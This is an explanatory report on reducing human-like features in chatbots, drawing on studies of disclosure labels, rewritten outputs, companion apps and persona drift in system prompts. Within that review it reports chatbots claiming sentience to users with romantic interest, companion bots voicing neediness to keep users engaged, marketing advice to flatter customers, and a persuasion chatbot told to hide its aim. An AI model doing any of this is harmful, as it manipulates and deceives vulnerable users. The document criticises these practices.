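Shneiderman would remove most human-like features, including the apology and the "I" in a refusal. In an essay on human-centred AI, Shneiderman (2021) dismissed the image of "a humanoid robot pretending to think" as archaic. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, takes a similar view. In the article that FlowingData quotes, she argues that AI is most promising when developers focus on specific tasks instead of trying to build "an everything machine".

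This position suits a billing assistant, whose customers want a correct bill. It is much harder to apply to a companion app, since an app with no name, no character and no "I" would hardly be a companion. Somebody who shares Shneiderman's view might reply that nobody should sell companion apps. That answer is coherent, but it doesn't much help a team that already has users.

Abercrombie and colleagues go less far. They argue against "gratuitous" human-like features and suggest that plain, functional output may be preferable, but they hold that whether a feature is a concern depends on its context. They worry less about somebody shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner than about a chatbot marketed as "empathetic". They also cite an analysis of reviews of commercial voice assistants, which found that agreeableness was the only personality trait users consistently wanted, and that users meant prompt,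 reliable answers by it. If that is typical, much of the personality that companies design may be of little use to anyone. Their approach would probably still remove most of the human-like wording from the utility company's reply, because the sympathy and the closing question don't help to correct the bill.

Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, treat human-likeness as a tool and ask whether it works. They think that depends on whether the cues imply no more ability than the system has, suit the purpose and the stakes, and fit the user's culture. They recommend conversational language in education but less of it in finance, and empathy in mental health but not in a search engine. As an example of cultural differences, the word "maybe" can seem polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans.

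Their first condition is close to question 1 and would exclude the same invented experiences. However, a feature that works very well for the company can be bad for the user. Xiao and colleagues list fostering trust and simulating companionship among designers' purposes, and they suggest that human-likeness might need to start high to engage people. A companion app could follow that advice and succeed in engaging users, yet leave them sadder whenever a conversation ended. Xiao and colleagues also recommend friendly avatars for children's learning, but Abercrombie and colleagues cite research in which children overestimated the intelligence of voice assistants and were unsure whether the assistants had feelings. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their framework on users.

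Another proposal is to let users adjust how human-like a system is. This accommodates different tastes. For example, a customer who dislikes small talk could turn it off. But this choice offers less protection to lonely users, who may choose the setting that makes them most attached.

The two sides differ mainly over the burden of proof. Shneiderman would require designers to justify each human-like feature, while Xiao and colleagues would let them use whatever serves the purpose. The two approaches should lead to nearly the same billing assistant but different companion apps. Shneiderman's stricter approach seems safer wherever the company profits from users' attachment, because the company's own judgment of what works is least reliable there.

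### What the business advice measures

Companies often rely on marketing guidance. *The Wharton Blueprint for Effective AI Chatbots* (McKinlay and Puntoni, 2025) collects marketing research and recommends human-like chatbots for some tasks and machine-like ones for others. Its stated aim is to increase customer satisfaction and sales.

| Situation | Chatbot they recommend | Main finding | What the researchers compared |
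|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, such as a loan approval | Human-like | Customers rated the company 8.1% higher | Two kinds of chatbot |
| Emotional matter, no time pressure | Human-like | Satisfaction was 18.4% higher | Two kinds of chatbot |
| Urgent task, such as rebooking travel | Machine-like | Human-like chatbots reduced satisfaction by 15.7% | Two kinds of chatbot |
| Angry customer | Machine-like | Customers were 23.4% less satisfied with human-like chatbots | Two kinds of chatbot |
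| Embarrassing purchase | Machine-like | Customers were 11.2% less likely to engage with a human-like chatbot | Two kinds of chatbot |
| Sensitive information | Machine-like | People disclosed 11.5% more to an AI | AI and human doctors |
| Bad news, such as a high price | Machine-like | People were up to 2.6 times as likely to accept the price from an AI | AI and a human |

The last two rows don't support the recommendations beside them. They compare software with people, so they cannot show whether a machine-like chatbot does better than a human-like one. Many of the other findings come from scripted chatbots or imagined situations, often in a single industry. Even so, the table is useful evidence against the assumption that friendlier is always better for business. A utility company handles many urgent and angry messages, and McKinlay and Puntoni give billing disputes as an example of where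 to use a machine-like chatbot.

*The Wharton Blueprint for Effective AI Chatbots* (2025), Knowledge at Wharton's short summary of the guide, recommends human-like AI for complaints but machine-like AI for customers who are likely to be angry. This advice is difficult to follow because people who complain are often angry. A company would have to detect the customer's mood before choosing a style.

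A more serious problem is that this advice serves customers' interests mainly when they coincide with the company's. McKinlay and Puntoni recommend that machine-like chatbots flatter customers, because people are less likely to suspect a machine of manipulation. In the research they cite, flattery made people 12.5% more likely to accept a product recommendation. They also suggest describing AI as magical to people who know little about it. Both tactics would pass a review that checked only for human-likeness, and the flattery works better because the chatbot seems less human. Question 5 should therefore cover any way the seller gains from users being less wary, not only from their affection.

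### Why a fixed list is not enough

DeVrio and colleagues doubt that simple dos and don'ts can fully address anthropomorphism, because perceptions of it vary by person and context and can even conflict. Their argument is convincing for hedges, apologies and pronouns. For example, a hedge such as "maybe" can prevent an accident in one product but waste the reader's time in another.

The argument against a fixed list is less convincing for plain falsehoods. A rule that the system never tells a sincere user that it is human hardly needs exceptions, and a reviewer can check it in seconds. Akbulut and colleagues describe near-consensus that AI systems should clearly disclose what they are. Writers and reviewers also need something definite to work from, so every team will end up with some kind of list. Each team should write its list for one product, give the reason for each entry, and revisit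 the list when the product or its users change.

### Whose language counts as human?

Any list of features to remove has to call some wording more human-like than other wording, and DeVrio and colleagues warn that this can demean people. Calling emotional language "more human" implies that people who express little emotion are less human. Readers also tend to notice the language of less powerful groups and to take the standard variety as neutral, so a team that deletes slang and dialect may think it has made the text less human when it has only replaced one group's style with another's. Abercrombie and colleagues add that people whose dialect a system processes badly already have to change how they speak to use it.

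Making a chatbot use minority dialects is not clearly a remedy. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a chatbot's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. One chatbot wrote in standard American English and the other in the participant's own variety.

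Speakers of African American English and speakers of Queer slang both relied more on the standard English chatbot than on the one that used their own variety. The researchers had expected both groups to rely more on the chatbot that used their variety, and to trust and prefer it. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard English chatbot more, preferred it and found it less frustrating. Speakers of Queer slang also found it less frustrating, but they had no significant preference overall and felt more social presence from the chatbot that used slang.

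These results concern a machine's imitation of a dialect during a short quiz, so they do not show that speakers think their own dialect is unsuitable for serious matters. The imitation may have been poor, since Basoah and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models struggled to produce African American English. It may also have seemed false, because the dialect suggests membership in a community that no chatbot belongs to. Greater reliance on standard English could reflect its prestige rather than better judgment of the answers.

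The objection is a good reason for teams to change how they justify their decisions. If a reply claims that the system has moved house, the team can delete the sentence because it is false. That reason doesn't rank anyone's way of speaking, whereas "this sounds too human" raises the question of who talks like that. For matters of style, the team can ask whether customers understand the wording and want it. A system that replies in only one variety of English should still understand the others.

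### People who come for support

Removing warmth may also fail people who want comfort. Ferrario and colleagues found researchers who argue that human-like chatbots can widen access to care and offer support when people need it. The works they reviewed cover benefits much less than risks. The reviewers suspect this is partly because the field is young and lacks mature evidence. A shortage of studies showing a benefit is therefore a weak reason to think there is none.

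However, the people who might benefit most from human-like features are also among the most exposed to harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that a bad reply can have grave consequences for somebody in crisis who has no other help. Even McKinlay and Puntoni, whose purpose is commercial, warn that companion chatbots often fail to recognise signs of distress. Warm wording can make such a system seem more able to help than it is.

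Some people may also find it easier to ask for help from a system that seems less human. The finding on embarrassing purchases supports this, and Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like robots in healthcare can make patients ashamed and reluctant to share important information. A customer who has fallen behind on her bills might likewise prefer software that seems unable to judge her.

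A team can usually remove a chatbot's claims of feeling and need without making it cold. The chatbot can still be patient, acknowledge what users feel and direct them quickly to a human professional. The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues suggests that a chatbot can usefully recognise feelings without claiming to share them.

Removing warmth from an existing product can distress users who depend on it, as happened with Replika, so the decision differs from leaving warmth out of a new product. Akbulut and colleagues recommend explaining such changes and involving users in making them. It would be sensible to remove the system's expressions of need first, since these put pressure on users, and to leave ordinary friendliness alone until the team has seen how people react to the first change. But Ferrario and colleagues found no tests of techniques for reducing human-like cues in the works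 they reviewed, so the safest order and speed are unknown.

### Two products, six features

Suppose one team applies the six questions to the utility company's billing assistant and another applies them to Mia, the character in the companion app. The app is for adults, charges a monthly subscription and openly presents Mia as an AI. The decisions in the table are judgments, and other teams could reasonably disagree with some of them.

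| Feature | Utility company's assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Limit. "I've found your bill" is clear and harmless, but decisions and promises should name the company, so that the customer knows who is responsible. | Keep. A character can hardly talk without "I", and the claim that follows the pronoun matters more. |
| Empathy | Limit to a short acknowledgement of the problem, and omit it if the customer is angry or in a hurry. | Keep wording that recognises the user's feelings, because many users come for support. Remove claims that Mia is lonely or needs the user, which create a false duty. |
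| Invented life history | Remove. It is false and does nothing for the customer. | Limit to stories that the user knows are fiction. The story should stop when a user sincerely asks what Mia is. |
| Human name | Remove. "Billing assistant" describes the product and makes it more obvious that it is software. | Keep, beside a visible AI label. The name is part of the character, and changing it could upset attached users. |
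| Memory statements | Limit to records that help with the task, such as the date of the move. The customer's stress is not one of them. | Keep if accurate, and let users see and delete the stored notes. Remove "I've been thinking about you", which implies a life between conversations. |
| Follow-up questions | Keep those the task requires, such as "What is your new address?" Remove "How are you feeling?", since the answer won't help to correct the bill. | Limit. Questions help people talk, but the company gains when users stay, so Mia should ask none after a goodbye. |

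Most of the utility company's decisions follow from questions 2 and 3. Its customers want a corrected bill, and a plainer sentence nearly always helps them just as much. Some of these changes will achieve little. In the financial adviser experiment by Reani and colleagues, a human name barely affected how human the adviser seemed, so the main reason to drop "Alex" is to make the disclosure clearer. The evidence on "I" is also weak, so the table doesn't include a complete ban on it.

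The companion app keeps more features because its users came to talk to a character. Questions 4 and 5 matter much more here, since some of these users are lonely and the company profits if they grow attached. The app therefore has to give up wording that the first three questions might have allowed. For example, it should not follow a user's goodbye with a friendly question. The question would not be false, and some users would enjoy it, but the company has too strong an interest in asking it.

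The invented life history is the hardest case. If Mia mentions a childhood by the sea, a user who has read the character's description will take it as part of the story. After several months, the same user may feel they know somebody who grew up by the sea, even though they would still say Mia isn't real if asked. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that simple human-like features may be tolerable when they only make a system easier to use. They find roles such as friend, partner or therapist more troubling because these carry expectations, such as loyalty, that no chatbot can meet. Labelling the story as fiction corrects what users believe about Mia, but they may still expect such things from her.

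The decisions would change with the facts. If teenagers could easily get into the app, the team would have to reconsider the romance and the life history, even if adult users wanted them. If the utility company used its assistant to contact people in debt, it would need a faster route to human staff and more care over what the assistant remembers. If the companion company could not identify the few users who were neglecting their own lives for Mia, it would have no good answer to question 6 and should not keep the features most likely to cause such neglect.

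## Rewriting outputs to make them less human-like

Once a team has decided which features to remove, someone has to write the replacement text. *Dehumanizing Machines*, by Cheng and colleagues, lists 28 types of change that people make to a system's output so that it seems less human. The list is a good source of ideas, but it does not show which changes reduce harm.

### How the researchers made the inventory

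The research started with 20 earlier papers. Eleven proposed changes to a system's output, but only five of those tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. Most of the papers also gave no concrete wording, so a writer who reads that a system should avoid claims of physical actions still has to work out what it should output instead.

In July 2024, Cheng and colleagues recruited 350 English speakers in the United States. Each person read four exchanges, each made up of a user's message and a system's reply. They highlighted any wording they found human-like, then rewrote the reply to make it less so. The 700 exchanges came from seven public datasets, and two people worked on each one. The researchers sorted the rewrites into types, 100 at a time, until they found no new types.

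In about 80% of the outputs, at least one of the two participants saw something human-like. The participants made every type of change that the earlier papers had proposed, plus 13 new types, such as replacing "we" with "people".

The table sorts the 28 types by the impression they are mainly meant to counter, although many counter several.

| Impression | Share of outputs where someone noticed it | Types of change | Example |
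|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | 40% | Remove claims to think or understand, self-evaluations, signs of creativity, speculation, unrequested detail, and doubt or confidence about facts | "Yes, I understand the problem. The smallest…" → "The smallest…" |
| Feelings or opinions | 46% | Remove opinions, moral judgments, advice, cultural knowledge and rudeness; add sources, and add doubt on subjective matters | "My favorite movie is…" → "An iconic movie is…" |
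| Social skills | 42% | Remove conversational phrases, customer-service language, empathy and interest in the user's views; make the text more formal or more mechanical | "Sure, I'd be happy to help! Here are…" → "Here are…" |
| Sense of self | 38% | Remove "I" and the system's name, possessives such as "my", and "we" | "we can help" → "people can help" |
| Physical action | 18% | Remove claims to a past or a physical experience; add that the system is an AI, what it cannot do, or how it works | "I voted for…" → "AI systems cannot vote" |
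| Tendency to err | Not counted separately | Correct mistakes | "to minimizing errors" → "to minimize errors" |

A short reply can need several changes. Cheng and colleagues estimate that "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" might need three: removing the pronoun, the expression of empathy and the question. Context also matters, as fewer participants objected to a system presenting itself as a person when the user had clearly asked for role-play.

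The instructions probably influenced the results. On the welcome page, the researchers told participants that text can be "too humanlike". Participants replaced "I" with "AI systems" and added reminders that the user was talking to an AI, but the researchers had shown them how to do both in worked examples. Participants also disagreed about whether less human-like text was better, and their stated preferences were spread across the whole scale.

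Cheng and colleagues did not test the rewritten replies on new readers, so the list may include changes that somebody only expected to work.

### How rewrites go wrong

Some rewrites keep the false claim. The participant who changed a teenager into "a young AI" was editing a reply about politics in which the system claimed to miss the calmer leaders of its youth. The rewrite removed the claim to miss them but kept the invented past, and it still showed political sympathy in the phrase "I can understand why one might".

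Some rewrites turn an opinion into a fact. When a user praised Taylor Swift, the system's reply began "I agree that" and called her one of the greatest pop artists "of our generation". A participant deleted both phrases. The edit makes the system seem less like it has a self, but it presents a matter of taste as settled. Changing "My favorite movie" to "An iconic movie" has the same effect. If a team is worried that a system sounds too authoritative, these rewrites make the problem worse.

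Uncertainty is harder to edit because the inventory includes both adding and removing it. Participants mostly added doubt when a claim was open to dispute and removed it when the reply seemed needlessly vague. This rule is sensible, but it only works if the editor knows the facts. In one exchange, a user asked why people no longer seemed to like fish tanks. The system apparently confused them with military tanks, and its reply began "Idk, I just remember hearing about them not being used in warfare". A participant rewrote this as "According to [source], fish tanks are being phased out of use in warfare." The rewrite removed the slang, the "I" and the false memory, but it also stated a hedged, nonsensical claim as fact and left a placeholder for the source.

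The inventory also treats removing doubt and removing confidence as one type of change, although they probably affect users in opposite ways. Removing "I'm certain" may lead a reader to check the answer more carefully, while removing "maybe" may lead them not to check it at all. Cheng and colleagues warn that the wording of uncertainty can reduce or increase overreliance. They cite Kim and colleagues, who advise against first-person expressions of confidence for this reason. A team that cuts "I'm not sure" should still state which fact is uncertain.

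Statements about a system's limits raise a similar conflict. Participants added some, such as "AI systems cannot vote". They removed others, such as "I am not designed to diagnose", because self-evaluation seemed human-like. In a health product, removing that statement could do far more harm than keeping the word "I".

Removing politeness can make a reply seem rude. One user thanked a system for some meal ideas, and the reply began "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." A participant deleted both sentences and the closing "Good luck!", but kept the advice to "stay consistent and positive". The edited reply lectures the user on healthy living without acknowledging the thanks. Other participants made replies more polite, for example by removing a snappish "I'm not sure what else I can tell you" from an answer about a shop.

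One participant made an output sound mechanical by replacing "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input." Cheng and colleagues distinguish this kind of wording from ordinary formality, because people's idea of robotic language comes partly from science fiction. A customer who reads it might imagine a film robot instead of a person, and neither is an accurate picture of a language model.

Some rewrites did work. When a user told a chatbot they would be back in 20 minutes, the chatbot replied that it did not mind waiting. A participant pointed out that it does not wait and changed the ending to "I will respond when you prompt me next." The sentence still contains "I", but it now describes what the software does. Correcting the claim seems more valuable here than removing the pronoun.

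### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Disclosure has more experimental evidence behind it than most other methods in the inventory. It can be a notice at the start, a permanent label, a periodic reminder, or a statement inside a reply. Most of the experiments tested labels.

A label makes a difference if people would otherwise believe they are talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students at German universities exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, taking them from real people or from PaLM 2, an older Google model. They told some participants the partner was human and others it was an AI, whether or not this was true.

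After the conversation, participants rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-step scale. The average was 4.17 when the partner was labelled as human and 3.72 when labelled as AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with the AI label, closeness grew by 1.03 steps during the conversation, compared with 1.21 with the human label. It grew by about as much when an AI had actually written the answers, which described the life of an invented 25-year-old student.

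Labels have similar effects on how people judge support and advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice as slightly less empathic (d = 0.27) and slightly less reliable (d = 0.28) when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but equally easy to understand. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone, so mentioning human involvement may not restore trust.

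*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes the same pattern for sympathetic replies: people tend to rate AI-written ones as more empathic, but less so when they know the source. A study summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found that people felt equally well heard by AI and by humans when both had accurate labels. An honest label therefore seems to reduce a supportive chatbot's appeal without eliminating it.

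These results are weak evidence about the effect of adding a notice to a product that everyone already recognises as an AI. The best evidence on that comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. Another saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same label, and their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

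| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference to persuasion, and had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards, although almost 30% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. The label probably had so little effect because it added no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI.

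Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that showing people a card with the chatbot's instructions halved its influence. People who saw the card also rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, which gives companies a reason to avoid such disclosures. The card revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal it, so the researchers cannot tell which of the three people reacted to. They also tested only political persuasion in a single conversation, not sales or companionship. Still, a utility company whose assistant recommends tariffs would probably inform customers better with "This assistant recommends only our own tariffs" than with a larger AI label.

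### What an AI label leaves uncorrected

A user can know that a chatbot is an AI and still believe it is conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations of people who developed delusional beliefs while using chatbots. All of them treated the chatbot as sentient. One wrote, "I believe your still as self aware as I am as a human". This person was comparing the chatbot with a human, so a notice that it was not human would not have contradicted the belief.

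The chatbots' own output may have encouraged such beliefs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. A company would do better to stop the model from producing these claims than to rely on a label at the top of the screen. The logs come from an unusual group, so they do not show how common these beliefs are.

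*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that users who call a chatbot conscious may be speaking figuratively, playing make-believe or expressing a sincere belief. Only the sincere believers are mistaken, so the others don't need correcting. A team should therefore ask users what they mean before concluding from their language that a disclosure has failed.

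A user with no false beliefs about the system may still respond to it as if it had a mind. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. People know they are looking at a cloud, and telling them so doesn't stop them from seeing the face.

### Repeating the reminder

Some laws, including New York's, require companion apps to repeat the AI disclosure during long conversations. New York's notice must also state that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion". This goes further than an AI label because it addresses what the user may believe about the companion's feelings.

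Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's attachments to chatbots, argued in an opinion paper of February 2026 that repeated reminders may not work and could do harm. Campos-Castillo sets out the reasoning in an interview by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*:

1. People who feel attached to a chatbot usually know that it is not human, and this has not prevented the attachment.
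2. Many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so, they believe, will not judge them or gossip. A reminder might encourage them to reveal more, and revealing intimate things tends to strengthen attachment.
3. Users may get comfort from a companion but feel sad that it is not real. Reminders could add to that sadness.
4. Someone who has nobody else may find it distressing to hear that their only companion is not real. In the worst case, this could contribute to suicidal thoughts, including a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality.

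The evidence for the first point is fairly good. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly all participants knew what they were talking to, and Kleinert and colleagues found that closeness grew despite an AI label.

The second point has weaker support. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI as clearly non-human, but similar to themselves in how it reasoned, tended to confide in it more deeply. But this is a correlation, and confiding a lot may have changed how people rated the AI. The study did not test whether a reminder makes anyone confide more.

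The first two points are also in tension. If users already know that the chatbot is not human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. The argument can still work if the reminder makes them think of that fact at a particular moment. But then the same reminder might also prompt some users to close the app and call a friend, as lawmakers presumably hope. Only a trial could show which effect is larger, and nobody appears to have published one.

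The risk to isolated users is the most serious part of the argument and the hardest to study. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide after writing about wanting to join the chatbot. The case is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that reminders cause such wishes. The researchers do not oppose all reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports their view that the risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation, and that a reminder is more likely to hurt someone who came out of loneliness than someone having a less emotional conversation.

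No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but other researchers have reached different conclusions about what companion apps should disclose. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends stating explicitly that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. In the study, people who revealed more about themselves to companion chatbots had lower wellbeing. This supports the worry about confiding, but unhappy people may have more to confide. The study also did not test whether the recommended statement helps.

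*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, recommends replies that are warm but honest about what the system is, and that show no jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves. The chatbot's ordinary output would then be consistent with its disclosures, so the app would not need a reminder every few hours to correct an impression it had created.

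*Digital Companionship* (2025) proposes opt-in periodic prompts that show users how the companion has supported them and present it as helping human relationships rather than replacing them. It also warns that forcing users into a strictly tool-like exchange may remove emotional benefits. The prompts sound kinder than a flat statement that nobody is there. However, reminding subscribers how much a product has helped them is also advertising, and it could increase their attachment.

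Until someone runs a trial, a company could put a clear notice at the start, before the conversation becomes emotional, and then give reminders on the schedule the law requires. Where the law leaves the wording open, later reminders could include a way to reach a person as well as a statement that the chatbot is not human. If a user is in crisis, getting them human help matters more than correcting their view of the software.

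### Disclosing it inside the reply

Many systems disclose that they are AI as part of an answer. Abercrombie and colleagues gave an example in which a user asks, "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?" and the reply begins, "As an AI language model, I don't have a physical form". They suggested replacing "I" with "Language models" and mentioning the data developers used to build the system, but did not test whether readers found the revised reply less human-like.

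Disclosing that the system is an AI makes sense when it answers the question, as in one participant's reply to "what are you studying?", which explained that an AI chat system would not be studying. Elsewhere, the disclosure can change the meaning. One output stated that "I" could not be both benevolent and a dictator. A participant replaced "I" with "An AI chatbot", which turned a remark about dictators into one about software. Another wrote "It is impossible to", which removed the "I" and kept the point.

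A badly placed disclosure can also be unkind. In one worked example that Cheng and colleagues gave their participants, a user wrote "i know you are an AI with no feelings" and went on to describe a breakdown. The original reply expressed sympathy and assured the user that they did not have to face it alone. The suggested rewrite removed both and opened with "You are interacting with an AI-based chat system," which the user had already acknowledged. A better rewrite would have kept the assurance, pointed to people who could help and left out the disclosure.

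As a simple rule, a team can have the system disclose that it is an AI inside a reply when the user asks what it is, sincerely asks about its life or feelings, or seems to misunderstand what it is. The rest of the time, a visible label gives the same information without interrupting the answer. The experiments described above all placed the disclosure outside the replies, so this rule rests on judgment rather than test results.

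### One reply, rewritten three ways

A utility company's customer reported a wrong address on her bill after a stressful move. The assistant replied, "Oh no, I'm so sorry! Moving house stressed me out too. I think we can fix this together. How are you feeling?"

| Degree | Rewritten reply | What the company gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | "Oh no, I'm so sorry! I think we can fix this together. How are you feeling?" | The only plainly false statement is gone. | Nothing the customer needs, but the reply still does nothing about the bill. |
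| Moderate | "Moving is stressful, and a wrong bill doesn't help. I can update the address. What is your new address, and what date did you move?" | The reply acknowledges the problem without claiming to share the feeling, and it starts the correction. | Some friendliness, and the apology. |
| Strong | "Address update required. Enter new address and moving date." | It is short and contains no "I", feelings or small talk. | Any sign that the customer's message made a difference, and any statement of who will correct the bill. |

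The light version takes seconds to write and removes four of the twelve labels the reviewers gave the original. It may be the right first step for a company that has found an embarrassing falsehood in a live product, but deleting human-like wording doesn't add help that the original reply lacked.

The moderate version adds that help, provided the assistant can update the address. If it can't, "I can update the address" is a worse falsehood than the one about moving house, because the customer will act on it. If the company made the mistake, the missing apology is easy to restore. The company can name the error and take responsibility for it by saying "We're sorry that we didn't update your address when you told us." This apology would be wrong if the customer is mentioning the move for the first time.

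The strong version would get the lowest count in an output review. It might suit a form, or a customer who types only "wrong address". It seems curt as an answer to someone who has just said she is stressed, and "required" makes the company's error sound like hers to fix. The missing subject also leaves it unclear who will act. A company that wants to avoid "I" could instead write "Our billing team will send a corrected bill", if that is true.

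The moderate version is probably the best of the three for this customer. None of the replies repeats that the assistant is an AI, because a label on the chat window can show this. No experiment has compared these replies, so the company should test the moderate version on real customers and check whether they get the right bill sooner and whether they find the assistant less human.

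## Building the changes in and checking that they hold

Rewriting one reply helps only the customer who receives it. To improve replies that nobody reviews before they are sent, a company has to change the system that produces them and then check new output. It can change the system prompt, filter the output, redesign the interface or train the model.

| Place | Who can change it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
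|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any deployer | It takes minutes to write and to undo | The model may follow it less closely as a conversation gets longer |
| Output filter | Any deployer | It can stop a specific sentence before the user reads it | It adds delay and false alarms |
| Interface | Any deployer | It works even if the text stays the same | It cannot correct a false sentence |
| Training | The developer, or anyone with an open model | It changes how the model writes by default | It may change other behaviour too |

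### A prompt with seven rules

Miller ran the most detailed test of a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 did each of 30 programming tasks 13 times with the seven rules as its system prompt and 13 times with no system prompt, for a total of 780 conversations. Each conversation had two turns: the task, then a short neutral follow-up such as "Right. What about edge cases?"

The prompt first describes the system as a text-processing function with no identity, preferences or feelings. Most of the rules that follow pair wording to avoid with a replacement. For example, "Let me read the file" becomes "Reading the file", and "Unfortunately, the test fails" becomes "The test fails".

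| What the rule prohibits | Matches with no system prompt | Matches with the seven rules |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 735 | 1 |
| Displays of feeling | 119 | 0 |
| Hedging | 116 | 23 |
| Stated preferences | 3 | 1 |
| References to earlier conversation | 4 | 6 |
| Chatty framing | 178 | 2 |
| Social pleasantries | 78 | 0 |
| Total | 1,233 | 33 |

With the rules in place, 93.1% of conversations contained no matches. Conversations were also 49% shorter, averaging 267 words instead of 528, and shorter text has less room for matches. Correcting for length makes little difference. Matches fell from about 6.0 to about 0.3 per 1,000 words, a drop of 95%, compared with 97% before the correction.

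A bigger concern is that the missing words may have been explanations and warnings that a programmer needed, rather than greetings and narration. Miller did not check whether the shorter replies were as correct or complete. He also did not test whether programmers check the code more carefully when the tool sounds less like a colleague, which is the main reason for the rules. The experiment used one model, and its prompt contained only the rules, whereas a real product's prompt usually contains many other instructions.

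The seven rules also suit a coding tool better than a help desk. A utility company that adopted all of them would get replies close to "Address update required." It could keep the format, with specific instructions and examples, and write rules that match its own decisions:

- Do not claim experiences, feelings or a life outside the conversation.
- If the customer mentions a difficulty, acknowledge it in one short sentence.
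- If the company made a mistake, name the mistake and apologise on the company's behalf.
- Ask only for information that the task requires.

Specific rules probably work better than a general request to sound less human. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the HumT measure of human-like tone, tried general requests and found that people disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic". They suspect that mentioning human-likeness in the prompt makes a model imitate a robot. Nobody seems to have compared specific rules with general requests on the same model, though, so a company should try both on its own messages.

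### Why a prompt may stop working

A two-turn test cannot show whether a model still follows its rules an hour later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on such drift, including an experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested explanation is that the system prompt becomes a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so it influences the next reply less.

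*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that over long dialogues, models' assigned personas faded and the models became more like the same models with no persona. If a company uses a prompt to restrain a model that is warm by default, the warmth would therefore tend to return. This is an inference, since the study tested assigned characters and not instructions to avoid human-like wording. A team can easily check for this drift by comparing the first few replies in its longest conversations with the last few.

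The subject of a conversation also affects how far a model drifts from its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations and found that they stayed close to this character when coding or writing, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions, so a technical subject does not guarantee a stable manner. Of the 23 models it tested, from 10 organisations, some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

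Many products summarise the earlier part of a long conversation to save space. In the *ContextEcho* tests, summarising did not reliably restore the intended manner, but a single reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted just before the next request, largely restored it. A company could add such a reminder every few turns, but it should also keep the original instructions in the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that a persona held better when it stayed in the system prompt than when it remained only in the conversation.

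Users can override a prompt too. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation, for example by telling a formal chatbot to talk like a close friend. When the chatbot's original style had been set by a prompt, these requests shifted its relationship-seeking score by about four points on a ten-point scale. Such requests are often harmless, and the chatbot should follow them when they are. But a companion app that stops its chatbot from expressing need, in order to protect lonely users, cannot rely on a prompt alone, because those users may be the ones who ask the chatbot to express need again.

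### Filters and interface changes

Miller recommends a second layer, in which a program scans each output and flags prohibited wording. The person using the tool then corrects anything that remains. The experiment tested only the prompt, so it doesn't show how much the other layers add.

A filter can catch stock phrases with a pattern search, but it needs a judge model to catch an invented life event. When such inventions are rare, most of the judge's flags will be wrong. These false flags matter less in a filter than in a measurement, because if the product generates a new reply after each flag, most of the affected users will notice only a short delay. The new reply answers the same message and may repeat the mistake, so the filter has to check it too. If the second reply also fails, the product can send a plain reply that a person wrote in advance.

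Deleting flagged sentences automatically is riskier. A filter that removes every "sorry" will also remove "Sorry, the amount I gave you earlier was wrong", and the customer may then pay the wrong amount. Many products display words as the model generates them, so the user may read a sentence before the filter has checked it. A company that wants to block wording has to hold back the reply until the check is finished.

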